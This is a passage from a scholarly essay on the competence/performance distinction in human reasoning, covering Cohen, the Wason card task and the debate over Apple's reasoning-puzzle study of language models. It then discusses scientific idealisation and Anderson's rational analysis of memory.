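The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that no experiment could support the bleak interpretation. He began by asking how anyone knows what good reasoning is. Logicians have no rulebook to consult. They start with particular inferences that strike people as plainly right or wrong, and look for simple principles that fit most of them, putting up with a few exceptions. Philosophers call this the method of reflective equilibrium. Cohen's argument then runs roughly as follows:

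1. The norms of reasoning are the simplest principles that fit most of people's untutored intuitions about which inferences are correct.
2. A psychological theory of people's reasoning competence consists of the simplest principles that fit most of the same intuitions.
3. The norms and the competence are therefore identical.
4. So when normal people reason badly, something must have interfered with a faultless competence.

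Cohen borrowed the idea of competence from linguistics. When a speaker loses track of a long sentence and finishes it ungrammatically, linguists attribute the mistake to memory or attention, not to ignorance of English. Cohen accepted that people make many mistakes in reasoning, as long as psychologists explained them in the same way. If people turned out to have a different competence, he wrote, it "would just generate evidence that called for a revision" of the norms.

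Cohen was right that logicians rely on somebody's intuitions, but Stich replies that he never says whose. French and English speakers have different linguistic competences, and so, to a lesser degree, do an Oxford don and a Shetland crofter. Cohen assumed that reasoning competence is the same in everyone, apparently because he thought it might be innate, but only research could show that. If people differ, his method will produce several sets of norms, and he gives no way to choose between them.

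He could say that each person's own principles are right for that person. But then a man who always reasoned stupidly, and whose intuitions approved of it, would be reasoning well. Or he could say that the majority sets the norms. Stich thinks most people ignore regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. For example, a pupil who does unusually well in one test will probably do less well in the next, even if she works just as hard. If the majority sets the norms, ignoring this tendency would be correct.

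In 1980, before Cohen's paper appeared, Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett pointed out that people may accept a bad rule even after thinking it over. Their example was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a number becomes more likely the longer it has failed to come up, and they quoted a nineteenth-century logic textbook whose author taught this as a principle of probability. He had plainly had time to reflect, so a lapse of attention is unlikely to explain his error.

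Stich and Nisbett proposed that when we call an inference bad, we are comparing it with principles that *experts* in that kind of reasoning accept on reflection. On this account, psychologists can test ordinary people's reasoning as they might test their knowledge of physics, and it wouldn't be surprising if many did badly. The textbook is a problem for this proposal too, since readers in its day presumably considered its author an expert. But we can also check the gambler's fallacy against data. A record of several thousand spins of a roulette wheel would show that overdue numbers come up no more often than others.

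The card task has no such simple check, and some psychologists now argue that the most common choices are a sensible way to gather information in everyday life. A critic of the experiments can therefore dispute the standard for a correct answer as well as the explanation of the mistakes.

### Telling a lapse from a missing ability

If Cohen can't settle the matter in advance, we have to look at the mistakes themselves. The card task has 16 possible selections, counting the choice of no cards. If people understood the task and made mistakes only through inattention, their wrong answers should be scattered around the right one. Instead, the wrong answers cluster on two selections.

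Wason and Johnson-Laird also showed people their mistakes. Some had said they needed to see only the hidden half of the card with a circle on the left. The experimenters had them unmask that card and the one with no circle on the right, which turned out to have a circle on the left. Many agreed that this second card made the rule false but still insisted that they had needed to see only the first, which a moment's inattention doesn't explain.

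Other errors also survive correction. Lee Ross and his colleagues asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and gave them false feedback on how well they were doing. The researchers then admitted that the feedback was false and showed each person the instruction sheet that had specified it in advance. People who had been told they were doing well still rated their ability above average.

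If haste, indifference or an overloaded memory causes a mistake, then more time, a reward or pen and paper should remove it. The card task makes little demand on memory, since all four cards stay in view. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine betting ten dollars on one of the two statements about Linda, 56% still wrongly bet on the feminist bank teller, down from 85% who chose it in the original question. The drop suggests that some people had answered the original question casually or understood it differently, though an imaginary bet is a weak incentive.

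The effect of realistic wording is harder to interpret. A defender of rationality can say that the people who checked the right envelopes understood conditional rules all along, and that circles and masks merely confused them. But the Florida students' results suggest a narrower ability to spot violations of the kinds of rule people have experience with. Whether the card task reveals a lack of competence therefore depends on how general a competence we mean.

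Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested whether reasoning errors are random lapses by comparing how the same people did on different tasks. If errors were random, someone who made them on one kind of problem would be no more likely than anyone else to make them on another. Hitchcock (2000) reports in a review that they gave people the selection task and tests of syllogisms, statistical reasoning and the evaluation of arguments. Scores were significantly correlated for every pair of tests except statistical reasoning and argument evaluation. Across two studies, the correlations between reasoning tasks were typically between 0.25 and 0.40, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

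They also compared the results with the students' scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test. The correlation was 0.39 for the selection task and 0.47 for syllogisms in which logic conflicted with belief, such as "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk", which is valid although its conclusion is false. In a second study of more than 500 students, a combined score on seven tasks had a correlation of 0.55 with the SAT. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation associated with SAT scores, about 16% for the selection task and 30% for the combined score.

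These results count strongly against random lapses as the main cause, but they don't rule out steadier performance errors. Students with higher SAT scores may be able to hold more in mind at once, and Cohen would say that limited memory interferes with competence. Some people may also be careless on every test they take. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because on every task some students with SAT scores below the group's average gave the textbook answer, and overconfidence in one's own knowledge was almost unrelated to SAT scores. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* gives correlations with intelligence of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 for a range of probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks, which are low enough that many intelligent people could still reason badly.

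Stanovich (1999) pointed out that even on problems most people get wrong, some people give the textbook answer. This is a problem for Cohen, whose argument requires people to share a single set of intuitions. More able students also tend to give the textbook answer, which is some evidence that it is right, though they may give it only because they have studied more textbooks.

### Fair comparisons between people and machines

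The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the same distinction to artificial intelligence in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). He argued that a machine and a person may perform differently on a test without differing in the ability the test is supposed to measure. Many of his examples were programs that label pictures. Changing a photograph's pixels very slightly can make such a program mislabel it, while people notice no difference. But human eyes can't register changes that small, so the comparison tests eyesight as well as the ability to recognise objects.

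Some programs also give confident labels to patterns that look meaningless. A person would call such a pattern meaningless, but the program has to choose a label from a fixed list. Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou asked people to guess which label a machine had given, and people tended to guess correctly. Firestone recommended giving people the machine's constraints, giving the machine people's constraints, or giving each a different task that lets it show the ability in question.

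For a language model, the relevant constraints include how much text it can produce and whether it can run a program. It also matters whether the problem has a solution. All three issues came up in 2025, when Apple researchers published a study of reasoning models.

### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules:

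- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place. Only one disk moves at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue pieces on a line must swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
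- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. The collapse began at 7 or 8 disks in the Tower of Hanoi, at n = 4 in Checker Jumping (24 moves), and mostly at n = 3 in River Crossing (only 11 moves). Near these points the models also began to write out less of their reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

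Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out. The collapse still came at about the same point, and the same thing happened with Checker Jumping. They took this as further evidence of a basic limitation. The result does rule out the explanation that the models couldn't find the method. But when someone who knows long multiplication goes wrong halfway through a forty-digit problem, we usually call that an error of performance. Failing to carry out a known method over hundreds of steps looks rather similar.

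### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One criticism was plainly correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat with three seats, but Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases and marked the models wrong for failing them. They dropped these cases in a revised version of their paper, but pointed out that the models had mostly failed from three pairs upwards, including in cases that have solutions.

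Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room. A model's output limit is a number of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten of them:

tokens needed ≈ 10 × (2^n − 1)

A model with a limit of 64,000 tokens could list the moves for 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) but not for 13 (about 82,000). The list for 8 disks takes only about 2,550. An earlier version of Lawsen's calculation put the limit at 6 or 7 disks, very close to the observed collapse, because it assumed that a model had to write out the whole list again at every step. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. The token limit no longer explains the collapse under the corrected calculation, and Lawsen suggested instead that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have.

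Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models were very accurate and used under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that they could produce a correct general method. It is weaker evidence that they could have worked one out themselves, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are a standard exercise and probably appear many times in the training text.

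Shojaee and colleagues rejected this kind of test, comparing it to letting students use software in an exam on integration by hand. Their objection is reasonable if we want to know whether a model can carry out the steps itself. But a model that fails to list a thousand moves yet writes a program to generate them has some relevant ability, and "collapse of reasoning" would describe its failure poorly.

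Their best reply to Lawsen was where the mistakes occurred. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, and with 10 disks within the first 100 or so of 1,023. A model that makes an illegal move that early hasn't run out of room to write its answer. They also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make a mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, after making more than 100 correct moves with 10. If each move carried the same independent risk of a mistake, the first one should come at about the same point in both.

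### What later tests found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each output short, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, with each request starting where the last one ended. The model still failed at about 8 disks. When two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of the moves, the pair did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without making progress.

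In River Crossing, by contrast, the model solved cases with as many as 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable ones. These large cases are easier than their size suggests because the boat had four seats. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, repeating the same two crossings until everyone is over. The model had much more trouble with four or five pairs and three seats, where the solution is shorter but has no such simple pattern. The length of a solution is therefore a poor guide to the competence needed to find it.

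Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tested Lawsen's suggestion that models stop too early. They gave six models Tower of Hanoi problems that fitted within the models' limits, and separated failures in which a model declared the task too long from failures in which it tried and got the answer wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two of the models in Apple's study, declared the task too long in 73% and 66% of their failures. The later Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 11% of its failures.

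So Lawsen was right about many of the failures, at least for those two models. Apple's team had analysed only answers in the format they asked for, which may have excluded many refusals and made wrong moves look more typical than they were. But all six models in the later study also had ordinary failures, and for four of them these were the majority.

Igbinedion and colleagues think that the models stop because they overestimate how long the answer will be. In answers that expressed concern about length, the models' estimates were about 24% too high, while in other answers they were 19% too low. However, the researchers asked for the estimates after the models had finished, so we can't tell from these figures whether overestimating made them stop. Further training on correct solutions that didn't mention a lack of room cut the problem by more than half. The models might have improved because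 this training taught them the puzzle, but training on all the correct solutions would have taught it too, and that improved accuracy less.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a different explanation for the sudden drop in accuracy. They propose that small inaccuracies in how a model picks out the relevant earlier text build up as a repetitive task gets longer, and cause a wrong answer once they pass a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of directions in which the errors can go. When q is 2, it reduces to

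accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. Suppose r is 0.0001. Accuracy is then about 98% for a task of length 50, 63% at length 100 and 11% at length 300. Someone looking at these scores might conclude that the model can do the short task and has no idea how to do the long one, although the procedure and the noise are the same throughout. The formula fitted well in most of Raju and Netrapalli's tests, which covered eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, but it failed completely in one case. It makes a steep fall in accuracy much weaker evidence of a missing ability.

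Tools can greatly improve performance on such tasks. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that frontier models solved about 1% of very long problems unaided, and 44 out of 50 when they could write and run code. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in keeping track of many steps, which pencil and paper help people do.

*LEAD* (2026) describes a more precise way to investigate this. The method supplies the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and has the model write down both its next move and the resulting position. This separates choosing a wrong move from losing track of the pieces. The test can also present one position at a time, without the history. If the model handled nearly every isolated position correctly but still failed the complete puzzle, we would have good reason to blame the accumulation of steps. If it kept choosing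 badly from the same kinds of position, we would have found something it can't do.

### When hidden competence explains nothing

In a reply printed with Cohen's paper in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* (1981), Kahneman joked that the defenders of human rationality recognised only two kinds of error, "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". He complained that they always had another excuse ready. They could say that the subjects were distracted, that the subjects had misunderstood the question, or that the psychologist had the wrong answer.

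Each of these excuses is sometimes true. River Crossing with six pairs and three seats was the experimenters' mistake. But an appeal to hidden competence becomes unfalsifiable when the person making it won't say what is interfering, or what would happen if it were removed. Lawsen's suggestion that models stop too early was a good hypothesis because it predicted particular statements in the models' answers, which other researchers could count. If they had found none, the suggestion would have failed. Someone who says only that the model could solve the puzzle with the right prompt has made no such prediction, because there is always another prompt to try.

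The opposite claim can become unfalsifiable too. If a critic attributes every failure to a lack of reasoning and every success to memorised text, no result could show that a model can reason. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models do better on the Tower of Hanoi than on River Crossing because the web contains more examples of it. That may well be true, and researchers could test it by rewriting both puzzles with unfamiliar objects and rules but the same structure. If the models' success came from memorised examples, it should largely disappear on the rewritten puzzles.

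If we give a system too much help, its result no longer shows what the system can do. A child who can add single digits could multiply enormous numbers if a teacher told her which two digits to add next and where to write the answer, but the knowledge of how to multiply would be the teacher's. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, asking a model for one move at a time is a fair way to test whether it can choose good moves. If the prompt also says which disk to move, a correct answer is no evidence that the model can plan.

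## What makes an assumption of rationality a sound idealisation

An assumption can be false and still worth making. A physicist calculating how fast a block slides down a slope may ignore friction, although every real slope has some. Lee (2010) recounts in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology* that the sociologist Max Weber defended the assumption of rationality by comparing it to a physicist's assumption of a perfect vacuum. But ignoring friction is reasonable on only some slopes, so the comparison helps only if we know what makes such an assumption reasonable.

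### Why scientists assume things they know are false

Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, sorted idealisations by scientists' reasons for making them. Some make a problem simple enough to solve, and scientists expect to remove them as their methods improve. Weisberg called these Galilean, following the philosopher Ernan McMullin. According to Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, McMullin didn't insist on removing the false assumption, but he thought there should be a principled way to do it.

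Friction is a good example. On a slope at angle θ, a block accelerates at

a = g sin θ

if there is no friction, and at

a = g (sin θ − μ cos θ)

if there is, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures how strongly the surfaces grip. At 30 degrees the frictionless answer is 4.9 metres per second squared. If μ is 0.02, roughly the value for steel on ice, the corrected answer is 4.7. If μ is 0.7, a block at rest won't move at all. Ignoring friction is nearly right in one case and hopeless in the other, and we know this because the theory tells us how to put friction back.

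Other idealisations, which Weisberg called minimalist, leave out whatever makes no difference to the result. For example, one explanation of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, assumes that the molecules never collide with each other. They do collide, but at low pressure including the collisions would not change the predictions, so scientists have no reason to add them even with better computers.

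Scientists may also use several models that are each false in a different way. The US National Weather Service uses three models whose assumptions contradict one another, because it found this gave the most accurate forecasts. Nobody there expects a single best model to replace them.

An economist could defend assuming full rationality on any of these grounds, but each needs different evidence. She might say that individual mistakes make no difference to the price of wheat, which is a claim about wheat markets that could be false. If she says only that assuming rational buyers makes the equations solvable, she still has to find out how much the mistakes matter.

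Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, thinks that idealisations can be worth keeping permanently even when they leave out something that matters. Too many causes affect any event for us to follow them all, so we understand it by grasping simpler causal patterns. Biologists often assume that a population is infinitely large, though they know it isn't. This lets them ignore genetic drift (chance changes in how common a gene is) and see what natural selection does. Potochnik thinks the assumption is acceptable even when drift affected the outcome, as long as drift didn't overwhelm selection.

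On her account, an assumption is acceptable if its error is insignificant given its role in the model and the model's purpose. Assuming an infinite population is useless to someone studying genetic drift. Assuming that people never miscalculate may help an economist see how a tax changes what people buy, but it can't help a psychologist who studies miscalculation. Dennett's definition of belief was no use to Stich for the same reason.

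### Testing the assumption

These accounts suggest four questions to ask before assuming that someone is rational:

1. Is the effect of what we are leaving out small, or at least known?
2. Can we add corrections, and do they improve the fit?
3. Does the result survive reasonable changes to the assumption?
4. Can our purpose tolerate the remaining error?

An idealisation can be sound without meeting every criterion. Leaving out a large effect does little harm if we can correct for it, and we don't need a correction if the effect is negligible.

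An idealised model of reasoning is harder to correct than a frictionless model of motion. Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, distinguished simplifications that we can reverse by adjusting a quantity from those that remove essential structure. He read Cherniak's work on finite reasoners as showing that traditional theories of rationality remove essential structure. An ideal reasoner draws every conclusion at once, so it never has to decide what to think about or when to stop. Real reasoners constantly make these decisions, and we can't explain how by making the ideal reasoner slightly worse.

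This doesn't settle the matter, because scientists seldom remove idealisations neatly in other fields either. *Deidealization* describes modellers who have to reformulate or recombine parts of a model, and concludes that it is often misguided to think of simply reversing an idealisation. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, use examples from physics to argue that scientists can check an idealisation without fully reversing it, by comparing it more loosely with more realistic models. In chess, we could similarly compare a perfect player with one who looks only four moves ahead. If the two nearly always choose the same move in simple endgames, assuming perfection does no harm there. For reasoners in general, the most developed correction adds to the model the time and effort that thinking takes.

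The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that demand can fall when prices rise even if buyers don't choose rationally. In a simple version of his argument, each buyer has £20 to spend on apples and bread and divides it at random, with every split equally likely. Buyers spend an average of £10 on apples, so they buy an average of 5 kilos when apples cost £2 a kilo and 2.5 kilos when the price doubles. Economists would expect the same drop in demand from rational buyers, but these buyers ignore the price. An economist can therefore safely assume rationality to predict that demand will fall, but she can't cite the successful prediction as evidence that buyers are rational.

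Other results are fragile because a small error can change what the agent does. The cleaning robot that had to choose between docking and finishing the hall should finish the hall if its battery has more than a 0.6 chance of lasting. Misjudging that chance by 0.05 won't affect the robot's choice if the true chance is 0.3, but if it is 0.58, the robot could try to finish the hall and end up stranded.

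### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that don't

How much a mistake matters also depends on its form. Suppose 100 people estimate the weight of a parcel that weighs 10 kilos. Their estimates are independent and right on average, with a standard deviation of 2 kilos, so individual guesses are often a kilo or two out. The standard error, which measures how far the average of all the guesses is likely to be from 10, is much smaller:

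2 / √100 = 0.2

Now suppose that everyone also tends to guess 2 kilos too high. The average will be close to 12, and asking ten thousand people will only bring it closer to 12. In general, for n independent estimates,

expected squared error of the average = bias² + variance / n

which comes to 0.04 for the unbiased group and 4.04 for the biased one. Averaging also works less well when people share some of their random error, perhaps because they all saw the same smudged label. If any two guesses have a correlation of 0.25, the standard error never falls below 1, however many people we ask.

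Full rationality may therefore be a fair idealisation of a noisy reasoner but a poor one of a biased reasoner. Davidson found what looked like noise early in his career, when he was an experimental psychologist. He and Merrill Carlsmith had people choose repeatedly between pairs of options, and some of their choices were inconsistent. But almost all the inconsistencies disappeared when the researchers pooled each person's choices and treated the option chosen more often from each pair as the one that person really preferred.

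Pooling wouldn't have had that effect if someone had steadily preferred tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. It would have made the cycle easier to see. The result therefore suggests random variation around consistent preferences. But people also became more consistent over six sessions without any reward or feedback, which noise alone doesn't explain. Davidson couldn't construct a formal theory to explain this, and gave up experimental psychology.

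Lee thinks Donald Davidson drew the wrong lesson from his early experiments with the philosopher Patrick Suppes. Davidson had treated rationality as a simplification that experiments could overturn, but he later made it a condition of having beliefs and desires at all. Lee thinks the fact that subjects' choices improved during the experiments was no reason to abandon the simplification. The serious challenge to it came from Tversky and Kahneman, who found errors that don't cancel out.

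In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, while the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. Only 22% of another group chose it when it was described as leaving 400 people to die, which is the same outcome, and asking more people would not have closed the gap.

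A known bias is easier to correct for than an unknown one. A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kilos heavy still shows whether someone has lost weight, and once she knows about the fault, she can subtract 2 kilos to get her true weight. A forecaster who knows how people respond to the wording about deaths can likewise allow for that response.

Random mistakes can also do damage that averaging does not undo. Suppose our 100 people are bidding for a painting worth £10, and each bids what he thinks it is worth. If their estimates average £10 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of £2, the highest bid will typically be about £15. The mistakes cancel in the average, but the painting goes to the person who overestimated its value the most. Sometimes there are no other attempts to average over, as when an astronaut sets the controls wrongly and may not get a second chance.

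### Is an inconsistency like friction?

Carr, in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, distinguishes two kinds of idealisation. A descriptive idealisation is a simplifying assumption, like the frictionless plane. A normative idealisation describes perfect rationality, the standard that beliefs ought to meet. Inconsistent beliefs are arguably a failing, whereas friction on a real slope is not. Carr holds that the ideal standards are genuine norms, not approximations to more realistic ones, and that they apply to us even though we can't satisfy them.

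This difference might seem to defeat the comparison with physics. When a block slides more slowly than the frictionless model predicts, the physicist corrects the model, whereas we correct a boy who gives the wrong change. We wouldn't revise arithmetic however many sums people got wrong, which is the point of Dennett's comparison with the rules of chess. Someone who uses rationality both to predict behaviour and to judge it can therefore defend a bad prediction by pointing out that the person *ought* to have done what was predicted.

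That is a good reason to keep the two uses apart, but not to give up the descriptive one. Dennett's bet that mathematicians will say thirty-five could fail as plainly as any prediction about a sliding block. Engineers also use ideals to describe and to evaluate. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and gives off waste heat at 300 kelvin can turn at most half of the heat it takes in into work:

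1 − 300/600 = 0.5

If a real engine manages 35%, an engineer can say that it falls short and then look for what is wasting the rest.

The comparison is also weaker because a person, unlike a sliding block, can notice when she departs from the ideal and correct herself, for example by changing beliefs that conflict. Her acceptance of the standard may therefore be one of the causes of what she does next. This makes rationality a better assumption for people who notice their mistakes and care about them. The assumption helps less with the Wason subjects who kept their answers even after turning over the card that refuted them.

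Colyvan (2013) questions the contrast in *Idealisations in normative models*. He argues that many so-called norms of rationality are mere idealisations that simplify theorists' work, much as physicists treat fluids as incompressible. For example, decision theorists often give an agent an exact probability for every outcome. A woman who thinks rain is fairly likely but can't choose between 0.61 and 0.62 doesn't fit their model, yet it is hard to see what she has done wrong. Forgetting a visible asteroid is a much clearer failing, so for each departure from the model we have to ask whether the person or the model is at fault.

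According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his book *As If*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah thinks that assuming full rationality leads to too many false predictions to describe behaviour in detail. He also rejects full rationality as a norm, because people with limited powers of calculation would probably do better with simple rules of thumb than by trying to live up to it. The reviewer replies that a standard can be correct even if trying to follow it makes us do worse. A golfer who thinks about the perfect swing may hit the ball badly, but that gives us no reason to change our idea of a perfect swing. The reply seems right, but Appiah's argument still matters when we criticise people, because we have little reason to blame someone for using a quick rule if careful calculation would have served her worse.

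Appiah uses the assumption for a different purpose, to define degrees of belief. He imagines "Cognitive Angels", who are like us but have unlimited powers of calculation. On his definition, I am 70% sure of rain if I have a state that would play a certain role in my Angel's thinking, such as making it willing to pay up to 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains. The reviewer doubts that this will persuade anyone who dislikes definitions of this sort. Biases cause a further difficulty. If I would pay 70p for a ticket described as winning if it rains, but only 50p for the same ticket described as losing if it stays dry, the definition needs some way to decide which price shows what I believe.

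### How much error each use can tolerate

An assumption of rationality is easiest to check when it is used for prediction, because the forecaster can count her successes. The assumption is fairly safe for predicting the average behaviour of many people whose mistakes are independent, or a choice where one option is so much better than the rest that a small misjudgement won't change the outcome. It is less safe for predicting a single close decision, or anything that depends on the most extreme person in a group.

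Settling what someone believes is harder, because the error can hide in the answer. A physicist can measure friction separately by dragging the block along a level table. An interpreter has no such separate measure of a person's mistakes. Davidson and Suppes tried to work out both beliefs and desires from choices between gambles, assuming that people maximise expected utility. Suppose Anna knows that a spinner is equally likely to stop on red or black, and values money in proportion to its amount. She is also drawn to red for no good reason, as strongly as if betting on it earned her an extra £1. An observer offers her £11 if it stops on red, and raises the prize for black until she doesn't mind which bet she takes. That happens at £13, because

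0.5 × 11 + 1 = 0.5 × 13

If the observer assumes that only the prizes and their probabilities affect Anna's choice, he will solve 11p = 13(1 − p), where p is the probability of red, and wrongly conclude that she thinks red has a 54% chance. Repeating the offers wouldn't help, because her attraction to red is a bias. But if he makes the prizes about ten times larger, the extra £1 matters less, and the same calculation gives just over 50%. What Anna believes about the spinner shouldn't depend on the size of the prize, so he could infer from the change that something was wrong with his assumption.

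An explanation that appeals to rationality has to rule out cases like Becker's random buyers, where assuming rationality predicts the result but rationality plays no part in producing it. One way to do this is to change what people know or stand to gain and see whether they respond as rational agents would. For example, commuters who take the quickest route out of habit behave like commuters who have compared the alternatives, until roadworks make another route quicker.

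Some models of rational or well-adapted behaviour explain only how something *could* happen. Rohwer and Rice discuss the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals compete for a resource. Hawks fight until they are hurt or the other animal retreats, and doves retreat from a fight. If the resource adds V to an animal's fitness and an injury subtracts C, with C greater than V, the population settles at a proportion of V/C hawks. If V is 2 and C is 10, one animal in five is a hawk. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, so it describes no real species that fights over mates. But it shows that selection acting on individuals can produce restraint, which biologists had often explained as a benefit to the species. Similarly, a model in which sensible depositors all withdraw their money because each expects the others to do so shows that a bank run can happen without panic,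 but not that any actual run did.

Currie (2018), in *Big Dragons on Small Islands*, objects that Potochnik undervalues highly particular explanations. This limitation is serious when someone like Otto has to answer for what he did, because a pattern that holds for most employees may leave out what mattered in his case.

Researchers can tolerate a lot of error in an assumption that they use only to find questions. Weber recommended studying a stock-market panic by first working out what investors would have done if emotion hadn't affected them, and then using emotion to explain how their actual behaviour differed. The method goes wrong if the researcher overlooks a reason they had for selling. An investor who sells because she urgently needs cash to repay a loan will look as if she panicked, unless the researcher knows about the loan.

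Lee describes psychologists who use the assumption more cautiously. They assume that participants interpret questions sensibly, by the ordinary rules of conversation. Someone asked to compare "bank teller" with "feminist bank teller" might reasonably take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Experimenters have begun to check how participants understood a question, and they can revise the assumed rules when the evidence goes against them.

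## Explaining behaviour as the best use of limited resources

Since about 1990 some psychologists and computer scientists have tried to repair the assumption of rationality by accounting for the time and effort that thinking requires. They ask what a person or machine ought to do in its actual surroundings, given how much it can compute. A mistake may then result from using a method that works well overall. This is hard to show, because almost any mistake looks sensible if we suppose that avoiding it would have taken too much time or effort.

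### Anderson's rational analysis

The psychologist John Anderson (1991), in *Is human cognition adaptive?*, proposed to predict how people think by assuming that their thinking is the best response to the demands of their environment. He called this method rational analysis. OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lists six steps, which in substance run:

1. State exactly what goals the system has.
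2. Build a mathematical model of the environment to which it is adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about the limits on its computing.
4. Work out the best behaviour, given the first three steps.
5. Compare this with the results of experiments.
6. If the predictions are wrong, revise the assumptions and try again.

The predictions depend mainly on the second step, because they come from the statistics of the environment rather than from a theory of how the mind is built.

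Human memory seems a poor candidate for this treatment, since people forget so much that they want to remember. Anderson and Schooler, in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), answered that any system with a huge store of information must sometimes fail to find things, because keeping everything within easy reach would cost too much. They took the goal to be finding useful memories without wasting effort on the rest. The best arrangement is then to make a memory more available the more likely its owner is to need it now, which they called its need probability. The only limit they assumed was that it costs something to consider a memory. If p is the need probability, G the gain from finding the right memory and C the cost of considering one, a search should stop when

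pG < C

If finding the right memory is worth 50 times the effort of considering one, it makes sense to ignore any memory with less than a 2% chance of being the right one.

Anderson and Schooler modelled the environment using two years of *New York Times* headlines, a collection of speech to children, and nearly five years of Anderson's e-mail. Readers have to recall who a person named in a headline is, and Anderson had to recall who had sent him a message. For each word or sender, they looked at how often and how recently it had appeared in the previous 100 days (or 100 utterances, for speech), and whether it appeared in the next day or utterance.

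In the headlines, a word's chance of appearing matched the share of the previous 100 days on which it had appeared. The chance also fell with the time since the last appearance, steeply at first and then slowly. For e-mail, the odds of hearing from someone who last wrote D days ago were about

odds = 0.34 × D^(−0.83)

This gives a 25% chance of a message if the person wrote yesterday, 5% if they wrote ten days ago and 0.7% if they wrote a hundred days ago.

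Forgetting follows a curve of the same type. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus published tests of his own memory for lists of nonsense syllables, in which he measured how much effort he saved when he relearned a list. Anderson and Schooler fitted his results with

savings (%) = 47.6 × T^(−0.126)

where T is the delay in hours. Savings are about 48% after an hour, 32% after a day and 21% after a month. Many psychologists had expected people to lose a constant fraction of what remained in each hour. Someone who went from 48% to 32% in a day at a constant rate would have almost nothing left after a month.

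The records also reproduced a more puzzling feature of memory. People who study something twice do better on an early test if the two sessions were close together, but better on a late test if the sessions were far apart. Similarly, a word that had appeared twice in quick succession was more likely to appear again soon, but after a long absence, a word whose appearances had been widely spaced was more likely to return. Mentions two months apart suggest a lasting topic, whereas two in the same week may belong to a passing story.

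Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, had objected that an earlier version of this work depended on extra assumptions about the environment for its predictions. The *New York Times* headline counts answer this objection well, because nobody could adjust them to fit Ebbinghaus's data. But the curves match in shape and not in steepness, with an exponent of 0.126 for Ebbinghaus and between 0.73 and 0.83 for the three records. Anderson and Schooler argued that the exponents need not agree, because test scores reflect need probability only indirectly. They also admitted that someone could still call the resemblance a coincidence.

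Headlines are also a rough guide to what people need to remember. According to OECS, Anderson and others returned to the question in 2023 with large collections of Twitter messages and Reddit comments. The new data led them to change the model and make precise predictions for further memory experiments, as the sixth step requires.

### Choosing the most informative card

In *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, Oaksford and Chater (1994) applied the method to Wason's card task, which most people get wrong by the standards of logic. They suggested that people choose the cards from which they would learn most about whether the rule holds in general, rather than looking for a card that breaks it.

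Their everyday example is the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people sick. You meet four people. One has eaten tripe, one hasn't, one feels sick and one feels well. You can ask the first two whether they feel sick and the other two whether they have eaten tripe. The person who has eaten tripe and the person who feels well correspond to the two correct cards, since only they could turn out to have eaten tripe without getting sick. The person who feels sick corresponds to the card that many people wrongly choose.

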